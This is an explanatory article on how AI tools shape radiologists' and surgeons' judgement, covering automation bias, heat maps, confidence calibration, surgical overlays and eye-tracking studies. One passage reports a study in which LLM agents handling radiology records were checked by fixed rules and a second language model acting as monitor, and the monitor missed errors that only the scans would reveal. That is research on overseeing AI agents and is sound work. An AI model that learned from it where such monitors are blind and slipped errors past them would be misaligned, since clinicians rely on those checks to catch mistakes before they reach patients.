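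Another option is to hide the AI's result from radiologists until they have finished reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this approach in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where scans with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them. The AI therefore could not anchor the initial readings, though it could still influence the meeting. According to Eisemann's team, one radiologist plus AI in the same study found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

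### Scans that nobody reads

If radiologists rarely find cancer on scans tagged as normal, a screening programme could leave those scans unread. Eisemann's team simulated this with the PRAIM data. In the simulation, reading work fell by 57% and recalls were 15% lower than in the comparison group, while the cancer detection rate was 16.7% higher. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers, out of 1,679 in the AI group, that radiologists found on scans tagged as normal.

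Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a similar calculation from Norway, based on 30,724 three-dimensional mammography examinations. Sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut reading by about 70% but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

Such losses may be acceptable if the time saved goes to harder cases. Bernstein points out in his AJMC interview that a programme can choose a more cautious threshold, so the AI wrongly clears fewer scans but radiologists have more to read. At any threshold, though, no human reads the scans that the AI clears, so the programme may learn of a missed cancer only when the woman develops symptoms.

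Clearing scans would also make cancer more common among those left for readers. If 6 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer and the AI removes 70% of scans, including few of those with cancer, the rate among the rest rises to almost 20 in 1,000. Readers might then miss a smaller share of cancers but recall more healthy women, as seemed to happen in the Stockholm study.

### Editing a report someone else began

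Drafting software gives the radiologist a complete report before she has reached her own conclusions. Her task changes from describing what she sees to checking whether the draft is right. As with marks, omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements.

In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of six trainee radiologists and two medical students in Aachen. Each reported on 35 chest X-rays in three ways: in free text, with an empty template, and with a template that AI had filled in. The AI graded a fixed list of findings and did not generate prose. The table gives agreement with a panel of experts as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

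| Reporting method | Time per X-ray | Agreement with experts | Rapid eye movements across the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 seconds | 0.58 | 205 |
| Empty template | 37 seconds | 0.60 | 123 |
| Template filled in by AI | 25 seconds | 0.71 | 97 |

The template accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved, and the AI for the other 12. Among the more experienced readers, the AI's contribution was not statistically significant. Readers looked at the report for 11 seconds with free text and 4 with the AI-filled template. Their eye movements did not differ significantly between the empty template and the AI-filled one, so there is no clear evidence that the AI's entries made them examine the X-ray less. With eight readers, however, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

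The AI's own agreement with the experts was 0.81, higher than any group of readers achieved with its help. The readers did engage critically with the template, as Khoobi and colleagues infer from this gap, but on balance their changes moved the reports away from the experts' verdict. The radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities had the same difficulty choosing when to overrule it.

Generative models write whole reports, which are harder to check than a template with a line for every finding. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a model that produces a CT report and its reasoning. In a preliminary test, two radiologists read ten scans unaided and, after a short distraction, reviewed each one with the model's draft, which they could copy and edit. They then rated how useful the draft was and how much time they thought it saved.

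Reading the images before seeing the draft gave radiologists their own opinion to compare with it, but a department that buys drafting software to save time has little reason to keep that step. Opinions about a draft also don't measure how many errors remain after editing. To measure that, researchers would need to give radiologists drafts with known errors and count how many are left in the signed reports. If 10 of 100 drafts contain a serious error and radiologists correct seven, three patients get a wrong report. For comparison, the hospital would still need to know how many serious errors radiologists make when they write reports themselves.

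Software can check some of the text before a person sees it. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* on six AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The agents worked from invented patient records, not images, to summarise who had been told about a finding, prepare notes for cancer meetings and update follow-up plans. Some records included a misleading document, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body.

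Without added safeguards, 19.4% of attempts contained a serious error. Fixed rules, such as checking that a cited report existed and was current, reduced this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a second language model as a checker lowered the rate to 13.2%. About two thirds of the actions the safeguards blocked would have been harmless, but they went back to the agent for revision, so these false alarms did not interrupt a clinician.

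The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant attempts, whether or not they went on to make an error. When they did make an error, they had usually found the information and misjudged it. The checker could catch some of these errors because it had the same records. But it did not see the scans, so a checker of this kind could not tell that a draft had left out the gallbladder patient's lung nodule unless another document mentioned it.

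## What the screen shows: marks, explanations and confidence

Software that finds the nodule at the bottom of the gallbladder patient's lungs can draw a box around it, give it a score or recommend a follow-up scan. The radiologist learns something different from each display and has something different to check.

| Display | What the user learns | What the user still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
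| Box or outline | Where the suspicious spot is | Why it is suspicious, and whether anything lies outside the box |
| Suspicion score | How the spot ranks against others | How often spots with that score turn out to be disease |
| Saliency map | Which regions most influenced the output | What it was about those regions that mattered |
| Similar past cases | Which images the software treats as alike | Whether they are alike in a way that matters medically |
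| Confidence score | How sure the software is | How often it is right when it is that sure |
| Recommendation | What to do next | The reasons, and whether they hold for this patient |

Scores are easy to misread. The mammography software in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* scores regions from 1 to 100. A region that scores 80 is more suspicious than one that scores 40, but not necessarily twice as likely to be cancer. To know how likely cancer is at a given score, a radiologist needs records of what share of regions with that score were cancer.

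### How software makes a heat map

Grad-CAM is a common way of making saliency maps. It works on neural networks that pass an image through many layers of pattern detectors.

1. The network analyses the image. One of its last layers produces a stack of small grids, each of which records where one learned pattern appears and how strongly.
2. The software picks one output, such as the score for "suspicious", and calculates how much that output would change if each value in the grids rose slightly.
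3. It averages these changes over each grid. The average is the grid's weight, which is positive if the pattern tends to raise the score.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero.
5. It enlarges the result to the size of the image and lays it on top in colour.

Suppose there are only two patterns, A with a weight of 0.5 and B with a weight of −0.2. Over a dense spot in the breast, A has a strength of 4 and B has a strength of 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. At the edge of the breast, A is 0 and B is 5. The total is −1, which is set to zero, so the edge stays uncoloured.

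The grids are often coarse. In a seven-by-seven grid, each cell covers about 2% of the image, and the map looks smooth on the screen because it has been enlarged. Grad-CAM also produces a map even when the network's output is wrong. If the network has mistaken a blood vessel for a nodule, the map may highlight the vessel, and a radiologist could take this as confirmation of a nodule.

### Heat maps in Milan

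The Milan experiment in which readers followed wrong AI ratings about a third of the time also tested whether heat maps would help. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, half of which showed cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists read the examinations first unaided, then with an AI's BI-RADS-like ratings, and finally with both the ratings and Grad-CAM heat maps, with at least a month between rounds.

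The researchers had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category without telling the readers. In half of these altered cases, readers saw the rating before making their own decision. In the other half, they decided first and could then revise.

| Readers' error | Rating alone | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an altered rating they saw first (automation bias) | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
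| Revised a correct first reading towards an altered rating (anchoring) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

On the cases with unaltered ratings, accuracy was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with AI and heat maps, so the readers had not simply become more dismissive of the AI.

The heat maps may not account for the whole improvement, because every reader used them last, after seeing the same mammograms twice and spending a full round with an AI whose ratings were often slightly off. That experience may have made some readers more careful. A second group that did the third round without heat maps would have shown how much practice contributed.

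The size of the effect is uncertain too. The odds of automation bias were 62% lower with heat maps in the raw counts, but only 44% lower after statistical adjustment. There were also just six readers, two at each level of experience. The two least experienced followed 41.7% of altered ratings without heat maps and 20.0% with them. For the two most experienced, the rate fell from 30.0% to about 17%, so with heat maps the two groups differed by roughly two decisions out of 60.

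How the researchers created the errors may matter more than any of this. They altered the ratings, but the heat maps came from the network. If they left the maps unaltered, a reader could sometimes have noticed that a rating did not fit its map. When a real AI is wrong, the rating and the map come from the same faulty calculation and are likely to agree.

### When the explanation supports the mistake

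In a 2024 experiment, 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each looked at eight chest X-rays and then saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some doctors saw a box around the region that supposedly supported the diagnosis. Others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison. Three radiologists had prepared the boxes and examples to fit the diagnoses, including the wrong ones.

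| AI's diagnosis | Doctors' accuracy with a box | Doctors' accuracy with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped doctors more than examples did when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance, and doctors got about three in four diagnoses wrong with either explanation. They also agreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers interpreted this as doctors relying on the AI without checking it. Doctors might also have agreed faster because boxes are easier to check, but if they had been checking well, they should have rejected more of the wrong diagnoses.

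Every doctor in the experiment saw an explanation, so the results cannot show whether having one is worse than having none. The doctors rated the advice about equally useful with either type of explanation.

Less specialised doctors may have the most to gain from marks. In an earlier German-led study, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, internal and emergency medicine doctors read chest X-rays significantly better with annotated AI advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. The less specialised doctors may also be more easily impressed by an AI that displays high confidence. In the 2024 experiment, boxes around correct findings helped them more than examples did, but only when the AI displayed high confidence, whereas radiologists saw that advantage only when it displayed low confidence.

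The format also seems to matter when language models explain their answers in prose. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists performed best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use themselves, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One plausible reason is that a reader can find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, whereas a wrong diagnosis in a list looks much like the others.

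### What "80% sure" should mean

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of 100 findings scored at 80%, about 80 should be real. The software is overconfident if only 60 are real and underconfident if 95 are. Even if the score is calibrated, chance will usually put the number anywhere between 72 and 88. Chance has a larger effect in smaller samples, so a radiologist who looks up the outcomes of ten such findings learns little about calibration.

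Calibration is measured across a group of findings, so a calibrated score can still be uninformative about an individual patient. If 10% of patients have lung nodules, software that displays 10% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help clinicians decide which patients to examine.

A score can also lose its calibration when the software moves to a new setting. Suppose a developer calibrates it on scans of which half show disease. A score of 80% then means that the software's evidence has multiplied the odds of disease by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. In a screening programme where one person in 100 has the disease, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. If the screen still displays 80%, about 96 of every 100 findings it labels 80% will be false.

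### Confident models and cautious ones

General-purpose AI models can often reach a correct diagnosis without being able to tell which of their diagnoses are correct. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza (2025) found that radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, against about 30% for the best model in September 2025. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that two months later a newer model scored 51% on the same test, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists.

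RadLE 2.0, released in July 2026, also tests confidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that 16 models diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. A high-confidence diagnosis earned full points if it was correct and lost the same number if it was wrong. A model could answer "I don't know" and score zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

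The maximum works out to 10 points per case. Suppose a model answers 100 cases with full confidence and gets 60 right. It gains 600 points and loses 400, for a total of 200. If it had answered "I don't know" on 30 of the 40 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 500 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but it did not have the best score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing uncertain cases to a human. Many of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the models built for medicine tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The test compared models with radiologists but did not examine how seeing a model's confidence affects radiologists.

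Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, describes results that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented at a 2026 conference. Their mammography tool sorts cases into three zones. Two zones mark the AI's positive or negative result as reliable, and the third marks cases where the radiologist should rely on her own judgement.

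Average sensitivity was 95% with the tool (Hall's summary gives 93%), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly. Human readers seem to have taken part, since the comparison includes unassisted reading and Bahl called for larger reader studies, but Hall does not say how many. Cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening, since about a third of the women whom unassisted readers cleared had it.

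An AI's uncertainty can also determine which scans people read. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study that tested this on more than 40,000 past screening examinations. If the AI had decided the cases it was certain about and radiologists had read the rest, the radiologists' workload would have fallen by 38%, with no change in recall or cancer detection rates.

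In the Dutch study, such a rule would have sent radiologists the mammogram of one woman whose cancer the AI missed, but not that of another. The researchers measured uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability of cancer is 50% and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 0% or 100%. Healthcare in Europe describes the first woman, whom the AI would not have recalled. Its uncertainty was 0.98, so radiologists would have read her mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes the second, who had an early, non-invasive cancer. The AI's uncertainty was 0.57, low enough to count as certain, so it would have cleared her by itself. One of the two radiologists who originally read her mammogram had also considered it normal.

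Drafting software could attach a confidence score to each sentence of a report to show the radiologist where to check first. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a way to train models to do this. Three raters judged 50 reports sentence by sentence, and the trained model's confidence in each report matched their judgments better than that of a model without this training. But a finding that the draft leaves out has no sentence to score, so every sentence in an incomplete draft could still deserve a high score.

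### What surgeons want to see on an overlay

A surgeon has less time to interpret a display than a radiologist does. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five additions meant to help them understand an anatomy overlay. The surgeons rated each addition on understandability, usefulness and other qualities. They all saw the same still image from an operation to remove a tumour of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, beside major arteries, that surgeons reach through the nose.

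| Addition to the overlay | What it displays | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Colours for how sure the software is at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | One percentage for each structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the view resembles the training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | Two of the most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | The regions that most influenced the outline | 3.62 |

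The surgeons did not rank saliency maps or nearest neighbours significantly higher than an overlay with no explanation. Some objected that the saliency map highlighted the most obvious anatomy, while the danger is in the transitions between structures. Others pointed out that the map did not show whether the outline was reliable.

Some surgeons found the certainty map too cluttered for live surgery, and some did not want to look away from the operation to read numbers. Nobody has established a safe threshold for the certainty score, and one surgeon asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?"

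A single score can also hide low confidence where accuracy matters most. If the software's confidence is 95% for nine tenths of an artery but only 40% for the edge nearest the drill, the average is still almost 90%. The map would show the doubtful edge, which may be why many surgeons preferred it despite the clutter.

Neither display necessarily warns a surgeon that a case is beyond what the software can handle. Surgeons have already used scores calculated from a model's ordinary output probabilities in live pituitary operations. Khan and colleagues explain that scores of this kind measure how ambiguous the scene is to the model, not how familiar it is. The model may therefore show high confidence in a patient whose anatomy looks unlike anything in its training data. Methods that measure familiarity often have to analyse each video frame several times, which makes them hard to use during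 an operation.

The survey measured only surgeons' preferences. The researchers drew the displays by hand with invented values, and they acknowledge that surgeons may have liked an explanation they misunderstood.

A related experiment, *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, measured trust and performance. Clinicians marked the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary, on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using an AI outline. Half were assigned a basic version, while the rest also received confidence labels, an explanation of the model and information about earlier publications on it. Sixty-four of the 70 clinicians finished.

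Median trust was 5 out of 7 in both groups on the clip where the AI did best. On the clip where it did worst, median trust fell to 3.67 with the basic version and 3.00 with the enhanced one. Calibrated trust should fall when the AI does badly, so the extra information helped, but surgeons with the basic version had noticed much of the problem themselves. They could compare the outline with the anatomy and with their own earlier attempt.

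Despite its lower trust, the enhanced group was not significantly more accurate on that clip, but its results were more consistent. The middle half of its scores for overlap with the correct outline spanned 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 in the basic group. This might mean that fewer people made a large error by following the AI. The enhanced group received the labels, the explanation and the publications together, so the experiment cannot show which of them made the difference.

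Extra information may also take up attention. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 19 neurosurgeons performed simulated operations with and without an AI system whose display included confidence figures. Their technique was better with the system, but they reported a higher workload. The trial tested the whole system, so the confidence figures may have had little to do with either result.

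### Facts alone, or facts with advice

An AI system can also help without offering an answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared organised information alone with information plus a recommendation in trauma resuscitation, the emergency treatment of badly injured patients. Thirty-five clinicians, 20 of them from surgery, listened to reports on 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. They had about two minutes to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

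In three cases, the clinicians had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the important facts as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment after the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | Statistically significant? |
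|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 times as high | No |
| Information and recommendation, against no support | 1.80 times as high | Yes |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 times as high | No |

The combination worked better than no support, but the experiment did not establish that the recommendation caused the improvement. Many clinicians decided before it appeared. They had already answered and moved on to the next case in about a third of the decisions where the display was due to give a recommendation. Correct recommendations led clinicians to change a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times, and wrong recommendations led them to change a right answer to a wrong one twice.

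The answers that clinicians chose while still listening are also hard to explain. Of these, 64% were correct with the display that would later show a recommendation and 55% with the display that gave only information, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap arises because early mistakes that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation no longer counted as early answers. These corrections were too few to explain the whole gap, so differences between the cases, or chance, probably contributed.

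Several clinicians said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think. Twelve said they ignored the recommendations. Some clinicians worried about the legal consequences of overriding a recommendation. An earlier recommendation might influence more decisions, but the system would have to make it before the team had finished examining the child.

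## How highlighting one thing makes people miss another

A display can cause a clinician to miss something even when everything on it is correct. Boxes and overlays draw attention to what they mark, which leaves less for the rest of the image. Experiments on radiologists and surgeons show how much people can miss this way, though only some of the experiments used AI.

### Missing what is in plain view

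Selective attention is the ability to concentrate on part of what one sees and filter out the rest. A radiologist needs it to pick out a nodule among hundreds of blood vessels. What people notice depends on their task. In laboratory experiments, people who tracked black shapes on a screen noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, while people who tracked white shapes did the opposite. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a radiologist searching for something light might be more likely to overlook a dark abnormality.

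Inattentional blindness, a side effect of this filtering, is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to another task. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often a team passes a ball, and about half do not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Hults and colleagues reserve the term for missing things people had no reason to look for. Someone who knows an object might appear will keep a little attention free for it, so missing it is a failure to divide attention well.

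Satisfaction of search means stopping after the first finding. For example, a radiologist who sees that an inflamed gallbladder explains a patient's pain may close the scan before checking the bottom of his lungs. If she missed a nodule there, it would not strictly be inattentional blindness, because she knows that lungs can contain nodules. The term would apply if she overlooked something unexpected, such as a piece of guidewire that nobody knew was in his body.

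The distinction affects what a hospital can do about these misses. People who do well on tests of vigilance tend to miss fewer second findings, so selection or training might reduce those misses. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles found that tests of attention and memory poorly predict who will notice something unexpected. For unexpected findings, Hults and colleagues recommend another review by someone with different expectations or a different task.

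AI marks could plausibly make either problem worse. A marked nodule gives the radiologist a first finding before she starts searching, and software that detects only nodules may lead her to treat her own task as finding nodules.

### A gorilla and a breast mass

In 2013, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not notice it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. All 25 people without medical training who did the same task missed it too.

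Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, repeated the gorilla experiment with real disease, which radiologists do need to find. They asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm on a series of chest CT scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across, visible on 17 of the 66 slices, and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards, 33 of the 50 said that the scan had shown no signs of breast cancer, and 15 said the same of swollen lymph nodes. Two of the 17 who reported the cancer may not have seen it either, because they had just answered that they noticed no other medically relevant findings.

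To check that the mass was visible, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and asked which abnormalities on a short list were present. One missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes. The list included "a breast mass", so the radiologists had a reason to look for one. The result shows that radiologists can easily see the mass when they look for it, but not how many would find it in an ordinary reading.

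In a study closer to ordinary work, neuroradiologists who read the MRI scans of 60 patients in the routine way overlooked a particular type of lesion in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that lesion missed it in an average of four or five.

Concentrating on one organ does not always make radiologists miss disease elsewhere. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, radiologists read abdominal CT scans believing the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but did not find significantly more abnormalities in it than in the other. These radiologists had to report anything that concerned them, whereas those who missed the breast mass only had to mark nodules. Radiologists in daily practice are also responsible for the whole scan, so they would probably miss fewer breast masses than the 66% in the nodule experiment.

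### Why experience offers little protection

Neither years of experience nor success at finding nodules predicted which of the 50 radiologists would miss the breast mass. In *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) found a similar result across 14 studies with 1,153 participants from various fields. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance.

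Experts sometimes miss unexpected things that novices notice. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid an image of a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They interpret this as a sign of skill, since the analysts had learned to ignore details that don't matter for matching prints. In another study, 38 of 46 medical students watching a video of a simulated operation noticed the patient's head move, but only 13 of 31 anaesthetists did. The anaesthetists may have been concentrating on the heart and breathing, which are usually more informative.

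### What surgeons missed behind an overlay

Hults and colleagues reviewed four experiments that tested whether surgical overlays have the same effect. In the first, published in 2013, Dixon and colleagues asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Some had a standard view, while others saw the outlines of hidden structures, such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves, drawn on the image. Nobody told either group that the model also contained a loose screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, where a surgeon could injure it.

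The overlay helped people steer more accurately, but only one of the 15 participants who used it noticed the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 with the standard view. If the overlay made no difference to what people noticed, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

Dixon's group then compared two ways of presenting guidance to 50 surgeons and trainees. Half saw it drawn on the camera image, and half saw the plain image with the guidance on a second screen. The second screen seemed to help people notice the screw, though the difference could be due to chance. It did not help with the optic nerve, which only one of the 50 noticed. Both groups steered equally well, perhaps because they had the same information.

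Marcus and colleagues compared styles of overlay. Fifty medical students and junior doctors, none of whom had used an endoscope, guided a probe through a model head to find an aneurysm. Every kind of guidance made them faster and more precise, but they were less likely to notice a surgical clip that did not belong there.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | Display | People who noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
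| Dixon, first | Screw or optic nerve | Standard view | 12 of 17 |
| Dixon, first | Screw or optic nerve | Overlay | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, second | Screw | Guidance on a second screen | 15 of 25 |
| Dixon, second | Screw | Overlay | 8 of 25 |
| Marcus | Clip | No guidance | 9 of 10 |
| Marcus | Clip | Guidance on a separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| Marcus | Clip | Solid overlay | 2 of 10 |
| Marcus | Clip | Wire-mesh overlay | 4 of 10 |
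| Marcus | Clip | Partly transparent overlay, on demand | 4 of 10 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab | No overlay | 7 of 24 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab | Wire-mesh overlay | 7 of 24 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab | Solid overlay | 5 of 25 |

In Marcus's experiment, people with guidance on a separate screen missed the clip about as often as those with an overlay. A separate screen doesn't cover the tissue, so graphics blocking the view cannot explain this. Following the guidance may have taken up attention.

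Hughes-Hallett and colleagues tested that idea by showing 73 surgeons and trainees a video of an operation, with or without an overlay. Some had to count the movements of two instruments, while the others just watched. A stray swab lay at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. The overlay made no substantial difference to how many people noticed either object. Fewer people noticed the swab when they were counting (3 of 39) than when they just watched (16 of 34). About 90% of each group noticed the suture.

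The researchers argued that the overlay had seemed harmful in Dixon's experiments because surgeons who used it had the extra work of keeping a tracked probe and a reference frame in view of a camera. But the video experiment has its own weakness. Its participants could ignore the overlay because it did not help them count instrument movements, whereas a surgeon who steers by an overlay has to keep looking at it.

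### Small groups and double surprises

Hults and colleagues doubt that these experiments measured inattentional blindness. Three of the four used two unexpected objects at once. Someone who spots a screw has reason to look for other oddities, so only the first object they notice is unexpected, and none of the papers reports which one people noticed first. Using two objects also makes people more likely to notice at least one. If people notice each object half the time, and noticing one doesn't affect the other, 75% will notice at least one.

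It's also unclear what the researchers counted as noticing. Dixon's group asked four questions, starting with whether the surgeon had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 participants in the first experiment reported anything unusual, though 13 said they had noticed at least one of the objects. Some may have seen the screw but thought it unimportant, and others may have said yes because the question suggested it. Marcus's paper says only that the researchers prompted people.

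These objections make the individual percentages unreliable, but they don't explain why the overlay group did so much worse in Dixon's first experiment, since both groups were shown the same objects and asked the same questions. Small samples are a bigger problem for the finer comparisons. Marcus's groups had ten people each, so the difference between two and four people noticing the clip is no evidence that a wire mesh is safer than a solid overlay.

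### Guidance from a scan is not guidance from AI

The overlays in these experiments came from image guidance, not machine learning. Image guidance takes the anatomy from a scan made before the operation and uses tracking equipment to line it up with the patient. AI software such as the pituitary overlay instead labels what it detects in the live video.

This could make AI overlays less distracting, because surgeons would not have to keep tracking equipment in view. But they would have to judge whether the software has labelled the right structure, and the four experiments studied distraction, not wrong labels. Developers could also train AI to recognise swabs and clips, which would help surgeons notice those objects but not a complication that nobody had thought to include.

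Graphics produced by AI probably also make people miss what is not highlighted, since the effect does not seem to depend on how a computer produces the graphics. Pilots with head-mounted displays followed their flight path better but were more likely to miss critical, unexpected events, and drivers with graphics projected in front of them were less likely to see pedestrians. The size of the effect with AI in a real operation is unknown.

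### Where radiologists look when AI marks the scan

Radiology researchers have used eye trackers to study directly how AI marks affect where radiologists look. In the Dutch experiment in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. To measure coverage, the researchers drew a circle around each point where a reader's gaze rested and calculated how much of the breast the circles covered. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, ran a similar experiment with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays, using boxes that imitated AI output. Their results below cover only X-rays on which a box correctly marked a nodule or mass.

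| With AI marks | Mammograms | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the abnormality | Rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | Rose by 1.3 seconds |
| Time until the first look at it | No significant difference | Fell by 1.3 seconds |
| Share of the breast or lungs covered | Fell from 11.1% to 9.5% | Rose by 10.5 percentage points |
| Total reading time | No significant difference | Rose by 4.9 seconds |

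In both experiments, radiologists looked longer at the abnormality when it was marked, but the results differed for the rest of the image. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the type of image and the task. The order of the sessions might also explain the difference. The Dutch radiologists read without AI first and with it later, while the Japanese radiologists had the boxes first. In both experiments, readers covered less of the image in the second session, when they had already seen the cases.

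The Dutch radiologists saw a risk category for the whole examination immediately and clicked a button to see the marks. Their gaze covered 7.5% of the breast before the click and 4.7% afterwards. This suggests that they concentrated on the marked spots, but they had already searched the breast once by then. AuntMinnie reported that readers' gaze in the Nottingham study also settled on fewer points when the AI had missed a cancer.

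Looking at less of an image is not necessarily bad. Experienced radiologists tend to look at less than beginners and still find more, and the Dutch readers were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts with AI. The danger is that readers will miss a cancer outside the areas the AI marks. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the Dutch experiment, describes a 50-year-old woman whose cancer the software rated as only an intermediate risk. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, but only four did with it. The eye-tracking results don't show whether the others had looked at the tumour less or thought it less suspicious.

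Looking at the right place is often not enough, with or without AI. Without AI, the Dutch radiologists missed a cancer in 165 of 900 readings. They had never looked at the cancer in only about 13% of those misses, and had looked at it for over a second in more than half. With AI, they missed 115, and had usually looked at those cancers too. Like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla, they saw the cancer but did not recognise it or did not think it needed a recall. A complete scan path therefore doesn't prove that a radiologist has noticed everything on it.

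### Interruptions

Other people and other screens also distract radiologists. *Attention Was All It Needed. Now It's Taking Ours* (Kim, 2026) cites an observational study in which radiologists were interrupted more than five times an hour. The interruptions took up 18% of their working time, and the radiologists started nearly 40% of them themselves.

An interruption could make a box drawn on the image more influential. When a radiologist returns from a phone call, the box is an easy place to resume, and nothing on the screen shows that she had not yet reached the bottom of the lungs. An image viewer could record which slices she has displayed, but not what she noticed on them.

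Kim distinguishes the ability to check an AI's output from the capacity to do so. A radiologist may know enough to find an error in an AI summary of a cancer patient's records, but checking every claim in it could mean reading years of documents while her worklist grows. Teaching her to judge AI output more critically improves her ability but doesn't give her more time.

### Showing less, or showing it elsewhere

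One response is to show the AI's marks only when the radiologist asks for them. The first Dutch experiment worked partly this way, and the researchers thought it might help radiologists keep to their own search. Gommers then tested the idea on nine radiologists, who each read 150 mammograms without AI, with marks on request, and with marks shown immediately. The AI was wrong on an unusually large number of these cases, giving a cancer a low score or a healthy woman a high one. The table shows the probability that a reader rated a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Guessing would score 0.5.

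| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks shown immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (102 cases) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AI wrong (48 cases) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

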